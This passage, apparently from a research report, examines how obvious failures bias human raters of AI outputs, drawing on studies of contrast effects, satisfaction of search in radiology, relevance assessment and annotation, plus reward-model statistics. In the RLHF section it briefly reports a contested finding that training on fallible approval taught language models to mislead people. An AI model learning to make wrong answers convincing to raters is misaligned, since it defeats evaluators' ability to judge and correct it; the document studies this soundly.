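Like the 2011 experiment with physicians, this one had no group that judged the robbery first, so the milder offences could have caused the whole difference by making the robbery look worse. The students also knew there were no right or wrong answers, so they had less reason than a rater with written rules to keep to a fixed standard.

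### When people won't scale down

The experiments in *Reluctance to Downplay* found the opposite of a contrast effect. People who judged a worse wrong first often condemned a lesser one just as strongly, as if a milder verdict would excuse it.

*Reluctance to Downplay Harm* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2022) describes four early experiments from this project, with 2,931 participants. In the comparison of Louis CK and Harvey Weinstein, the order mainly affected the punishment of Louis CK, the lesser offender. When people judged Weinstein first, they punished Louis CK more heavily, but Weinstein's punishment fell by only 0.2 points.

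The same pattern appeared when people chose prison sentences for pairs of invented crimes. They gave the two crimes more similar sentences when they judged the worse one first. In one pair, a man punches an elderly victim in the lesser case and uses a knife in the worse one. In another, the attacker injures one person or, in the worse case, two.

The wording of the question also mattered. Geiser and colleagues described two drunk drivers, one who had killed one person and one who had killed three. More people chose equal punishment when asked which driver deserved less punishment than when asked which deserved more. Raters might likewise declare more ties if asked which of two outputs is less harmful rather than more harmful.

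These results do not necessarily contradict the experiment on robbery. If people readily condemn more harshly but resist condemning less harshly, students who judged mild crimes first would give the robbery a longer sentence, while those who judged grave crimes first would not give it a shorter one, so the groups would still differ. The 2015 experiment with clinicians is harder to explain this way, because it had a baseline and the good performance scored above it after a poor one. But the same resistance may not apply there, since praising a competent trainee doesn't excuse anyone's wrongdoing.

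Geiser and colleagues found that people were reluctant to downplay moral transgressions even though the participants were recruited through Prolific, an online service where researchers normally don't learn people's names. In USC Marshall's *New Study Explores People's Reluctance to Downplay Moral Transgressions*, Ike Silver, one of the researchers, says people are reluctant because seeming to minimise an offence can damage their reputation. Anonymous raters have no reputation to protect, but they may carry the habit over from public life or want to seem decent even to themselves.

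Anonymity therefore probably weakens the reluctance without removing it. The reluctance should also be weaker for drug advice than for racist or abusive outputs, so for medical outputs like the silent answer, the results from physicians are probably a better guide than the results on sexual misconduct.

### What decides the direction, and how long it lasts

Rodríguez and Blanco suggest that the number of judgements people make affects whether they move towards earlier items or away from them, which is called contrast. People who form one verdict from several pieces of information tend to stay close to the first piece, as when a judge hears the prosecution's proposed sentence before the defence's, while people who judge each item separately tend to show contrast. By this reasoning, raters who score a model's answers one by one would show contrast, but a bad early answer about an overdose would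 lower the opinion of everything after it among raters who give a whole conversation a single score. The number of judgements cannot be the only factor, though, because the experiments with tones show that separate responses can also drift towards the previous item.

The more an item differs from the one before it, the more its rating shifts. In tone identification, the previous tone pulls judgments of the current one more strongly when the two differ more. In Yeates's experiments, contrast appeared when the performances were clearly different, but not when a poor performance followed a borderline one or when the differences in an exam were modest. An overdose answer should therefore shift the next rating more than another subtle failure would, whichever direction the shift takes.

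An item's effect on the next response also depends on whether the two are of the same kind, at least for sounds. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people identified the loudness of pure tones and hisses. The previous sound affected the response less when it was of the other type. People also made more errors after a change of type, which suggests that comparing a sound with the previous one normally helps them. An overdose answer may therefore affect the rating of the next answer about medicines more than that of a reply about tax law, though the sentences for robbery show that items of different kinds can still affect each other.

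If a shift in ratings comes from anchoring, it may also depend on the response scale. In one theory, an anchor changes how people use a particular scale, not how they perceive the item. A harm score of 5 for an overdose item would then affect the next harm score but not a judgement on a different scale. If the shift is instead a contrast effect that comes from raters noticing different features of the output, it should affect judgements on both scales.

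Most of these effects fade quickly. When people identify tones and get feedback, each answer shifts towards the tone just before it and away from earlier ones, and the shift away fades to nothing over several trials. In *Sequence effects in the categorization of tones varying in frequency*, tones up to two trials back affected which of two categories people chose. Raters of trainees and exam candidates seem to compare each performance with several recent ones, so one obvious failure would affect more of the later outputs, but each of them less.

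Longer pauses between items, or instructions to use a lasting frame of reference, seem to make people rely more on long-term memory and less on the previous item. But that memory can reflect an earlier set of items. Stewart and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed the loudness of a whole set of sounds from one day to the next, and people's judgements still leaned towards the previous day's scale. A rater who spent Monday on outputs full of overdoses might therefore score the harm of a missing warning too low on Tuesday, even if Tuesday's outputs contained no obvious failures.

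## When an obvious and a subtle flaw are judged together

A rater may also have to judge an obvious flaw and a subtle one together. A single answer may recommend 8,000 mg of ibuprofen a day and leave out the warning about warfarin. Or the rater may have to choose the better of two answers, one of which recommends an overdose. In either case, the rater can fail to record a subtle flaw even if their threshold hasn't changed.

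### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss others. They call this satisfaction of search, after an early theory that the first finding satisfies radiologists, so they stop looking. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a dense mass there, which turned out to be cancer. A later CT scan showed a second cancer in her left breast, and radiologists then found a faint sign of it on the original mammogram that they had overlooked. Such misses account for up to a third of some kinds of reading error, according to the review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

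If a rater only passes or flags each output, missing the subtle flaw doesn't change the verdict, because the overdose is reason enough to flag the answer. It matters when raters list the flaws they find or tick categories of harm. A developer who reads "wrong dose" on the report may correct the dose but leave the answer without the warning it needs. Missing the subtle flaw matters even more when the obvious one is trivial, because a rater who marks the answer down a little for a garbled sentence may never notice the missing warning.

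Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested whether people stop looking early. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, some easy to see and some blended into the background. Thirty-six scenes each had three versions, one with an easy face, one with a hard face and one with both, and each viewer saw only one version of each scene. Another 24 scenes had one easy face or none.

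The viewers, 60 people recruited online, knew that a scene could contain up to two faces. They clicked on each face they found, rated their confidence, reported whether the face was happy or angry, and then resumed searching until they chose to end the trial. They had 30 minutes for the 60 scenes and got feedback on their answers only during practice. Hollingworth and colleagues also ran a shorter version with 18 radiologists at a conference in Vienna.

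| | Lay viewers | Radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy face found when alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Easy face found when a hard one was present | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard face found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Hard face found when an easy one was present | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time before giving up, hard face alone and missed | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, easy face found and hard one missed | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

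The hard faces were identical in both versions of a scene, so the drop from 58.3% to 48.1% must come from the easy face. The viewers also gave up almost four seconds sooner when they had already found a face. For the radiologists, the 21.2 seconds include the time they spent reporting the easy face, so their search was shorter, probably around 17.5 seconds. Their drop looks larger than the lay viewers', but 18 people are too few for a firm comparison.

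After finding an easy face, lay viewers kept searching for an average of about 2 to 21 seconds, depending on the viewer. Those who searched longer found more of the hard faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54), and the presence of an easy face reduced their detection of hard ones less (r = −0.32). These correlations are consistent with early stopping causing the misses, but they don't prove it, and the second is modest.

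Researchers often measure this effect using only the trials on which people found the easy target first. This exaggerates the effect, because it drops the two-face scenes in which viewers happened to spot the hard face first but keeps every scene in which the hard face was alone. After correction for this bias, the expected detection rate for hard faces was 55.4% if finding the easy one first made no difference, but viewers found 46.2%. A study of raters' written lists of flaws could exaggerate the effect in the same way if it counted only the lists that begin with the overdose.

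### Stopping early or demanding more evidence

Other experiments suggest that people raise their threshold for reporting a second flaw instead of cutting their search short. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated nodule added and once without. Half of the X-rays also showed another abnormality. The nodule did not affect how well the radiologists could tell these other abnormalities from normal anatomy (p = 0.93), but it made them more reluctant to report them (p < 0.001). They spent about as long on each image with the nodule as without it.

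Perhaps a doubtful second finding seems less worth reporting when the patient will need more tests anyway. A rater who has already failed an answer for a wrong dose might likewise see less reason to report an omission that may not be serious.

However, when Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed older studies that used film, they found a loss of accuracy as well as a higher threshold. They could not explain why the loss had disappeared in the newer images.

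Equal reading times are weak evidence that people searched equally thoroughly. Hollingworth and colleagues point out that the total includes the time readers spend looking at the added abnormality. In an earlier study of CT scans, which readers view slice by slice, they spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, but the total time did not differ significantly.

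Stopping early can also look like a higher threshold in the data. Someone who reads only half of an answer misses the flaws in the other half but also raises no false alarms there, so hits and false alarms both fall. This may have happened in the forest experiment. Lay viewers clicked on a spot without a face in 4.6% of one-face scenes and 3.2% of two-face scenes. When these rates and the detection rates for hard faces are entered into the standard formulas, c rises from 0.74 in one-face scenes to 0.95 in two-face scenes, while d′ hardly changes (1.9 and 1.8). An analyst without the search times would conclude that the viewers had started to demand more evidence. The calculation is rough because the difference in false alarms is small and the formulas were not designed for clicks on a picture.

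In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell gave radiologists computer prompts that always pointed correctly to a lung tumour. The prompts did not prevent satisfaction of search, and the radiologists' threshold for reporting other abnormalities was, if anything, higher than in studies without prompts. Berbaum and Caldwell, too, suggest that the stricter threshold may itself reflect less searching.

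But early stopping is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Adamo and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In simpler searches for a letter T among similar shapes, people had looked at about half of the targets they missed. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, radiologists who followed a spoken checklist, which should help readers who stop too soon, were still much more reluctant to report other abnormalities when a nodule was present.

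What people have just found may also affect what they look for next. In simulated baggage screening, people were less likely to miss a second target if it resembled the first, for example if both were guns or the same colour. Adamo and colleagues also describe a study of X-rays from accident victims, in which radiologists showed less satisfaction of search when both fractures were minor than when one was major. If raters of text behave similarly, someone who has just found a wrong dose will be quicker to notice another wrong number than a missing warning.

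Raters who have found an obvious flaw may be especially likely to miss omissions, because no passage in the answer shows them. A rater can read every word of an answer and not notice that it never mentions bleeding, unless they think to check for it. Eye-tracking would show that the rater read the whole answer, but not that they had stopped thinking about what else might be wrong.

Searching the display again later seems to remove the effect, at least when displays are simple. Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014), in *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, had people search for Ts among similar shapes. When someone clicked on a T, the display vanished and returned three to five trials later without that T. People then found the faint Ts about as often as when those were the only targets, and so did airport security officers. Cain and colleagues think that a found target takes up working memory,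 which has time to clear before the display returns. But a new trial also makes people decide again how long to search and how much evidence to require, so the result fits the other explanations too.

### When people don't expect a second flaw

The mix of targets across the whole set also matters. In *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) report ten experiments with untrained people and non-medical images. They varied how common each type of target was, how much time people had, what rewards they got and how many targets they expected. All of these affected how many second targets people missed. Fleck and colleagues conclude that people miss second targets when they expect a particular kind of target to be rare and are under pressure to work efficiently.

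Both conditions are common in rating jobs. Raters learn to expect overdoses if overdoses greatly outnumber missing warnings, and many raters have a quota to meet. Obvious failures could therefore make subtle flaws harder to find even in outputs without an obvious flaw, though Fleck and colleagues studied misses that followed a successful find.

It can be reasonable for viewers to expect nothing more after the first find. In the forest experiment, a third of the scenes with an easy face also had a hard one, compared with half of the scenes without an easy face. Nobody told the viewers this, but those who sensed it had some reason to move on sooner after finding an easy face. Hollingworth and colleagues list the low share of two-face scenes among the features of their task that may have encouraged viewers to stop early.

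AI outputs probably differ in this respect, since a model that gets the dose badly wrong is more likely to have overlooked the warfarin too. Finding the overdose should therefore make a careful rater search harder for other flaws. A rater who searches less is making a mistake, though it isn't clear that the forest viewers were.

A case may also span more than one output. Cain and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists showed satisfaction of search even though the two abnormalities were on separate X-ray films, supposedly from the same patient. A rater who reviews a whole conversation may likewise find an overdose in the chatbot's first reply and then miss an omission in the third. The rater would then find fewer flaws, whereas contrast between separate items makes a flaw the rater has found seem milder.

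### Choosing the better of two outputs

A rater judging a preference pair doesn't need a threshold for flagging flaws. Obvious failures can still hide subtle ones because of how developers turn choices into scores.

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians. It assigns each output a score, r, and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

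P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, each output wins half the time. If they differ by 1, the better output wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 4.6, it wins 99% of the time. The natural logarithm of wins divided by losses in repeated comparisons gives an estimate of the gap between the scores.

Developers rarely have repeated comparisons of the same two outputs, so they train a reward model, a neural network that reads a request and an output and predicts the score. For each pair, the training program calculates a loss:

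loss = −ln P(preferred output beats the other)

The program then adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, which raises the preferred output's score and lowers the other's. The size of the push is 1 − P, so a pair whose outcome the network already predicts with 99% confidence gives a push of only 0.01, while one it predicts with 67% confidence gives 0.33.

Finally, developers train the language model to produce outputs that get high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training on fallible human approval made wrong answers more convincing to people. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this result to bugs. In the one setting they re-ran with fixes,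 the combination of rising rewards and falling accuracy no longer appeared.

### Why 1,000 comparisons can be worth 15

Suppose a developer wants to know how much better sound answers are than silent ones. Raters compare sound answers with overdose answers 500 times and prefer the sound answer in 495 (99%). They also compare silent answers with overdose answers 500 times and prefer the silent answer in 490 (98%). The estimated gap between sound and silent answers is

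ln(495/5) − ln(490/10) = 4.60 − 3.89 = 0.70

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from chance, is approximately

√(1/495 + 1/5 + 1/490 + 1/10) = 0.55

If the same raters compared sound answers directly with silent ones 500 times, a gap of 0.70 would mean about 334 wins for the sound answers. The standard error would be √(1/334 + 1/166), or about 0.10.

| | Comparisons | Estimated gap | Standard error | How often raters would prefer the sound answer to the silent one (95% interval) |
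| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each kind against overdose answers | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 41% to 86% |
| Sound against silent answers | 500 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 63% to 71% |

From the overdose comparisons, the developer can't rule out that raters see no difference between sound and silent answers, or even prefer the silent ones. The estimate depends entirely on 15 surprising choices, 5 against the sound answers and 10 against the silent ones. If the developer repeated the exercise with new raters who had the same preferences, the sound answers would by chance lose at least as often as the silent ones about one time in eight.

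Precision depends mostly on whichever is rarer, wins or losses. When nearly everyone rejects the overdose answer, another hundred comparisons add only one or two losses. About 15 direct comparisons of sound and silent answers would give the same standard error as all 1,000 comparisons with overdose answers. To match the precision of 500 direct comparisons, the developer would need about 34,000 comparisons with overdose answers.

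Carelessness makes the indirect estimate worse. Suppose raters choose at random in 2% of pairs, perhaps because they click too fast. The win rates against overdose answers fall to about 98% and 97%, and the estimated gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.41. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this bias. The gap estimated from direct comparisons would shrink only to 0.69, because a few random choices hardly change a win rate of 67%.

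The raters in this example still recognise the missing warning as a flaw, and would prefer the sound answer two times out of three if they saw it next to the one without the warning. But when either answer is paired with one recommending 8,000 mg of ibuprofen, it is clearly better, so the raters' choices provide almost no information about the difference between the two.

A reward model trained on such pairs may therefore give sound and silent answers nearly the same score, and the problem will not show up in its accuracy on those pairs. A model that gave no weight to the warning would correctly predict 98.5% of the choices between these answers and overdose answers, exactly as many as a model that scored the gap correctly. Its average loss would be only about 1% higher (0.0779 instead of 0.0770). In direct comparisons of sound and silent answers, the first model would do no better than chance,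 while the second would be right 67% of the time.

Pairs with overdose answers make the estimate of the gap less precise when they replace more informative pairs. If the developer kept all 500 direct comparisons and added 1,000 with overdose answers, the estimate would become very slightly more precise. With a fixed budget, however, each rater who rejects another overdose answer could have compared a sound answer with a silent one instead.

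## Evidence from document reviewers and annotators of text

People who check search results do a job much like rating AI outputs. They read one text after another, compare each with a loosely worded standard, and usually never learn whether they were right. Search engine developers rely on these verdicts to compare their systems, so researchers have closely studied how reliable the verdicts are.

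In a typical project, developers choose a search topic, collect documents that several search engines returned for it, and pay reviewers to mark each document as relevant or not. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) describes the rules at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The reviewers, typically retired information analysts, count a document as relevant if it contains anything they would use in a report on the topic, and they have to judge each document independently of the others.

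In these studies, marking a document as relevant corresponds to flagging an output as a failure. A document entirely about the topic is like the overdose answer, and one with a single useful sentence is like the silent answer. The comparison is limited because calling a document relevant doesn't imply that anyone did something wrong, and missing one rarely endangers anyone.

### The same documents in different sets

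Lawyers also use this kind of review to find documents relevant to a case. A program learns from the reviewer's decisions and picks the next documents to show. It can pick those it rates most likely to be relevant (relevance sampling), those for which its predictions are least certain (uncertainty sampling), or documents at random. Relevance sampling tends to fill the set with relevant documents.

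Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, tested in a laboratory whether the way a review set is selected changes people's verdicts on the same documents. Reviewers judged the documents relevant 54% of the time in random or uncertainty-sampled sets and 42% of the time in relevance-sampled sets (p < 0.0002). If relevant documents stand for failures, reviewers passed more of them when the set contained many other failures, as the hypothesis predicts.

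The difference is equivalent to raising the threshold for relevance by about 0.3 standard deviations, if all the documents are treated alike. Borderline documents probably shifted more, because some documents are so clearly relevant or irrelevant that the documents around them can't change the judgment. If half the documents were that clear, the share of the other half judged relevant must have fallen by 24 percentage points.

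Lower sensitivity is a less likely explanation, because a large drop in the overall share of flagged items suggests a higher threshold. In the earlier example, the number of outputs the medicine rater flagged fell from 71 of 200 to 44 when the threshold rose, but only to 63 when sensitivity fell, because extra false alarms made up for some of the lost hits. Reviewers also do not seem to have skimmed, since the time per document did not differ substantially between the kinds of set in Roegiest, *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery*.

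A reviewer trying to make few mistakes should have lowered their threshold for relevance under relevance sampling, at least compared with the random sets. The documents that relevance sampling excludes are mostly irrelevant, so a document with middling evidence is more likely to be relevant than it would be in a random set. Uncertainty sampling favours borderline documents, so a higher threshold under relevance sampling than under uncertainty sampling may have been sensible. The result is also the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people flag more readily when targets are common. It agrees with range-frequency theory and with Levari's experiments on judgements without feedback.

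Roegiest and Cormack note that Smucker and Jethani found an effect in the same direction in 2010, when people judged search results with a high or low share of relevant documents. Jethani (2011), in *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, set the share at 10%, 50% or 90%. Participants made the most mistakes at 90% and the fewest at 50%, although the difference between 10% and 50% was not significant.

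People did worst when 90% of the documents were relevant, which is surprising because calling every document relevant would have been wrong only 10% of the time. A raised threshold for calling a document relevant would explain this, because nine out of ten documents were relevant and could be missed. Boredom could also explain it, and the total number of mistakes isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

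None of these comparisons shows whether obvious failures have an effect beyond raising the failure share. Relevance sampling probably changes both the share of relevant documents and how obvious they are, since the documents a program ranks highest are likely to include the most clearly relevant ones. It may also make the documents more alike. A reviewer who has read four pages with the same facts may see little use in a fifth, despite the instruction to judge it independently. This effect would not apply to AI outputs, because a second missing warning is as dangerous as the first.

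### What reviewers saw first, and what they saw last

In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration and assessment*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) had 82 participants score documents one at a time on a four-point scale. Participants could not go back to change a score. There were three topics with 48 documents each. The first 20 documents differed in relevance between groups, and the remaining 28 were the same for everyone.

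Participants who started with many highly relevant documents gave lower scores to later documents, and those who started with irrelevant documents gave higher scores. Researchers call this threshold priming, and *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) tests for it in language models. The physicians who scored borderline trainees higher after watching poor ones showed the same pattern. The same doubt applies here, because the irrelevant documents may have raised the later scores as much as the highly relevant ones lowered them.

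The shift did not seem to be permanent. Scholer and colleagues concluded that people "re-calibrate" as they meet documents with more varied relevance. A run of overdose answers at the start of an evaluation set should therefore distort the ratings of much later items less. But raters who recalibrate are adjusting to the documents in front of them, not returning to a fixed standard. If overdose answers keep turning up throughout the set, raters may settle on a threshold that suits that mix.

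Sakai, Tao and colleagues, in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, relate this result to early experiments with printed documents, where reviewers avoided very high and very low scores at first because they might need them later. Sakai's group suspects that the seven-point scale largely caused this. A rater with only "flag" and "pass" can't save extreme scores for later, although Parducci and Wedell's results suggest that short scales have their own problems.

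In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz tested how judging one document affects the judgment of the next. They took 400 Bing queries and chose three documents for each, a target and two possible anchors. They split 220 professional reviewers into three groups. One group of 81 judged only the targets, and each of the other two judged one of the anchors and then the target. Three reviewers in each group labeled each document Bad, Good or Perfect, and the majority label was used.

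After an anchor they had labelled Good or Perfect, reviewers were most likely to give a relevant target the same label, which is assimilation. After a Bad anchor, they were less likely to label the target Bad than people who had seen no anchor, which is contrast. If the same holds for AI outputs, raters would be less likely to flag an output that follows either an obvious failure or a sound output.

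The evidence is strongest for Good anchors (χ² = 80.5) and much weaker for Perfect anchors (χ² = 6.8), the closest equivalent of obvious failures. The paper gives p values of 0.003 for Bad anchors and 0.009 for Perfect ones, but these match a test with one degree of freedom. With the two degrees of freedom the paper states, the p values would be about 0.012 and 0.034.

Part of the assimilation may come from differences between reviewers. Shokouhi and colleagues grouped the targets by the label reviewers had given the anchor, and the same reviewers then judged the target. Three reviewers who use "Perfect" freely will tend to give it to both documents, even if the first has no influence on the second. Such differences do not easily explain the contrast after Bad anchors, because reviewers who use "Bad" freely should have given that label to more of the targets, but reviewers gave it to fewer.

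Shokouhi and colleagues argue that the two teams' results can both be right, despite seeming contradictory. A single document may lead a reviewer to expect the next one to be similar but hardly changes what they expect of the whole set, whereas twenty documents do change their general standard. Similarly, when people identify tones by number, their answers move towards the last tone and away from earlier ones. If the same holds for raters of AI outputs, an overdose answer might help them catch a missing warning in the next answer, while many overdose answers during a job would make them pass more missing warnings overall.

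People may also carry over how carefully they read. Shokouhi and colleagues used six weeks of Bing logs to measure how long searchers stayed on the first and second pages they opened. Searchers who left the first page within 15 seconds also left the second within 15 seconds 46% more often than chance would predict. Bad results coming in groups could be one reason, but time spent on the same page for the same query also differed depending on whether searchers had opened another page first. An overdose answer takes only a few seconds to reject, and a rater who keeps up that pace could easily miss an omission in the next answer. This evidence is only suggestive for raters, because searchers can leave a page whenever they like and raters can't.

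### Drift over a long job

Reviewers' standards also change over hundreds of documents. Sanderson and colleagues found this in old TREC data by looking for pairs of almost identical documents that the same person had judged. Pairs with different verdicts were further apart in the list than pairs with the same verdict. If the inconsistencies were random slips, they should have been equally common at any distance.

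| Collection | Average distance when the verdicts matched | Average distance when they differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US government web pages | 165 documents | 248 documents |
| General web pages | 207 documents | 455 documents |
| Earlier TREC collections | 63 documents | 89 documents |

Verdicts on borderline documents drifted most. Among the general web pages, pairs that a reviewer had judged irrelevant once and partly relevant once were 510 documents apart on average. Pairs with one irrelevant and one highly relevant verdict were only 221 apart, hardly more than pairs with matching verdicts. So when a standard drifts, verdicts on subtle failures are likely to change first.

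Sanderson and colleagues think reviewers without a detailed specification compare each document with earlier ones they remember, and that the remembered documents change as the job goes on. When a reviewer gave two near-copies the same verdict, other near-copies were also more common between them, perhaps because these reminded the reviewer of the earlier decision. The data can't show what caused the drift, and the researchers had to assume reviewers worked through the documents in list order.

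Order seems to have mattered less in a more recent project. Sakai and colleagues built a collection of 10,333 topic–document pairs and compared a random order with one that put the documents most likely to be relevant first. They concluded that reviewers' training and motivation may matter more than the order. Both orders contained the same documents, so the comparison did not test the effect of adding or removing obvious ones. They also compared the resulting rankings of search engines, which can stay stable even if verdicts on borderline documents change.

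The people who had written the search topics judged every document, and so did other reviewers. When the topic writers rechecked the documents that only the other reviewers had called relevant, they decided that almost half were relevant after all. Experts who apply the outside standard can therefore miss subtle failures too, which affects any test of the hypothesis. Their own threshold may also have shifted if they work through a set full of obvious failures.

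### Hate speech and subjective writing

Annotators, who label texts to train or test language software, do similar work. Most of the evidence on order effects in annotation concerns the order of questions, not texts. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The task had five versions, all using the same 3,000 tweets, and each person saw up to 50.

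| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| For each tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| For each tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Annotators labelled tweets as hate speech most often when they judged all the tweets for hate speech before judging any as offensive. One possible reason is that someone who has already called a tweet offensive has registered an objection and feels less need to call it hate speech too. The difference was larger in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues describe. Annotators in that experiment labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3%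 when asked about it second.

All of Kern's annotators read definitions and examples beforehand and could reopen the definitions at any time, so written definitions alone do not keep a threshold constant. When a rating form has separate boxes for "harmful" and "low quality", the layout could determine which box raters choose for a missing warning. An experimenter who compares two evaluation sets has to keep both the form and the instructions the same.

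*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports one person's recollection about the effect of surrounding texts. Annotators scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 texts, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. Their new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones (0.58 and 0.42).

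In an interview afterwards, one annotator felt that after several subjective texts in a row, they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This describes a contrast effect, and it resembles Gingerich and colleagues' explanation for assessors' comments on trainees, in which the previous case changes what people notice in the next one. But people often explain their own judgements wrongly. The texts came in random order, so if the survey software recorded the order, researchers could check whether scores fell after a run of subjective texts.

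### An obvious flaw that spreads

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied people rating summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by early language models, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten types of error and then gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group gave only the overall score.

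The overall scores followed the errors more closely in the group that had gone through the checklist. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed the annotators. Some of the difference would have appeared without priming, because in that group the same people marked the errors and gave the scores. Someone who thinks a summary is wrong will mark the error and lower the score, but an annotator in the other group may never have thought the same summary was wrong.

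To check annotators' attention, Hosking and colleagues showed some answers next to the wrong request. A request for a guide to making gin, for example, might come with an answer about something else. Annotators ranked these misplaced answers below the other answer on the screen more than 97% of the time, so they almost always noticed this obvious failure.

Annotators also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than normal answers. A true statement doesn't become false when it answers the wrong question, and the instructions asked people to judge each kind of error separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an opinion of the whole answer first and then find errors to match. This is the reverse of satisfaction of search, in which finding one flaw makes people miss others. A rater who has spotted an overdose may overlook the missing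 warning, or may tick "incomplete" without checking because the answer is clearly bad, so we can learn little about the subtle flaw from the tick boxes.

The misplaced answers could also test the hypothesis directly, because each one shared a screen with a normal answer. If annotators also rated the same normal answers in ordinary pairs, someone could check whether they found fewer errors in an answer when it appeared beside a misplaced one. Hosking and colleagues have published their data, so this would take very little work.

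Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed many factual errors even though the outputs they rated contained very little that was harmful or ungrammatical. Under normal prompts, the crowdworkers marked 4.3% of outputs as factually wrong, while the researchers found errors in 20.3% of a subset they checked carefully. When the researchers told the models to sound authoritative, the crowdworkers' figure fell to 2.2% and the researchers' rose to 24.6%. Obvious failures are therefore at most one reason why raters miss subtle ones, and the tone of an answer may matter more.

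### What rating data record

The experiments by Hosking and Kern did not vary how many blatant items a rater saw. Existing red-teaming and human feedback data could fill part of this gap, because people often judge enough outputs for their judgments to shift. Van Doren and Ford's annotators, for example, scored at least 170 responses each on average.

The share of failures also differs greatly between sets like these. In the data that Wan and colleagues used, the human annotator counted fewer than 5% of the outputs as successful attacks. In Hosking's tests with ordinary requests, annotators marked fewer than 1% of outputs as harmful. Red-teaming a poorly protected model could produce mostly failures. If the hypothesis is right, raters in these projects would use different thresholds, and nobody could compare the resulting failure rates fairly.

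To look for a shift in old data, a researcher needs to know which outputs each rater saw and in what order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the data usually contain the requests, the outputs and the rater's choice, often with timestamps. Labels identifying individual raters are less reliable, and information on what raters had seen before, how long they had worked and when they took breaks is usually missing.

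With timestamps and rater labels, a researcher could reconstruct the order in which each person rated the outputs and test whether an output got fewer flags when the preceding ones were worse. The test is impossible without rater labels. It would work best if the organisers had assigned the outputs at random. Otherwise, a rater might see a run of bad outputs because one model or one type of request produced them, and the next output would be worse too. The researcher would also need verdicts from outside the set to know which outputs were subtle failures.

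### Strain as a rival explanation

If raters do pass more subtle failures after many obvious ones, the reason may be that the obvious ones are unpleasant to read, rather than that they make the next output look mild. Someone who has spent a morning reading graphic descriptions of violence may be exhausted or may have stopped reacting.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a version of this idea for preference pairs. They argue that working conditions can change a rater's state, and that the recorded choices then reflect that state as well as the outputs. Strain may carry over from other work, such as labelling violent content, or build up during the rating itself. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no new data. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say there is little direct evidence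 about people who rank outputs.

They use a short calculation to explain why a large number of ratings would not solve the problem. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from raters whose state has shifted, and the shift changes the probability of a choice by δ, then the average probability changes from p₀ to

p = p₀ + f × δ

If 20% of ratings are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points, a choice that should be evenly split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more ratings measures that 53% more precisely but doesn't bring it back to 50%. A reward model that fits these ratings exactly will score the favoured output 0.12 higher than the other, when the two scores should be equal. Training the language model on those scores can make the favoured kind of output more common.

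The formula also applies to contrast. If half of all ratings came from sets full of obvious failures, and raters in those sets flagged 12 percentage points less often, as Roegiest and Cormack's reviewers did, the overall flagging rate would be 6 points too low. Raters who worked through the same set would also shift in the same direction, so they could agree with each other while all passing the same silent answer. Good agreement between raters is therefore no evidence against either explanation.

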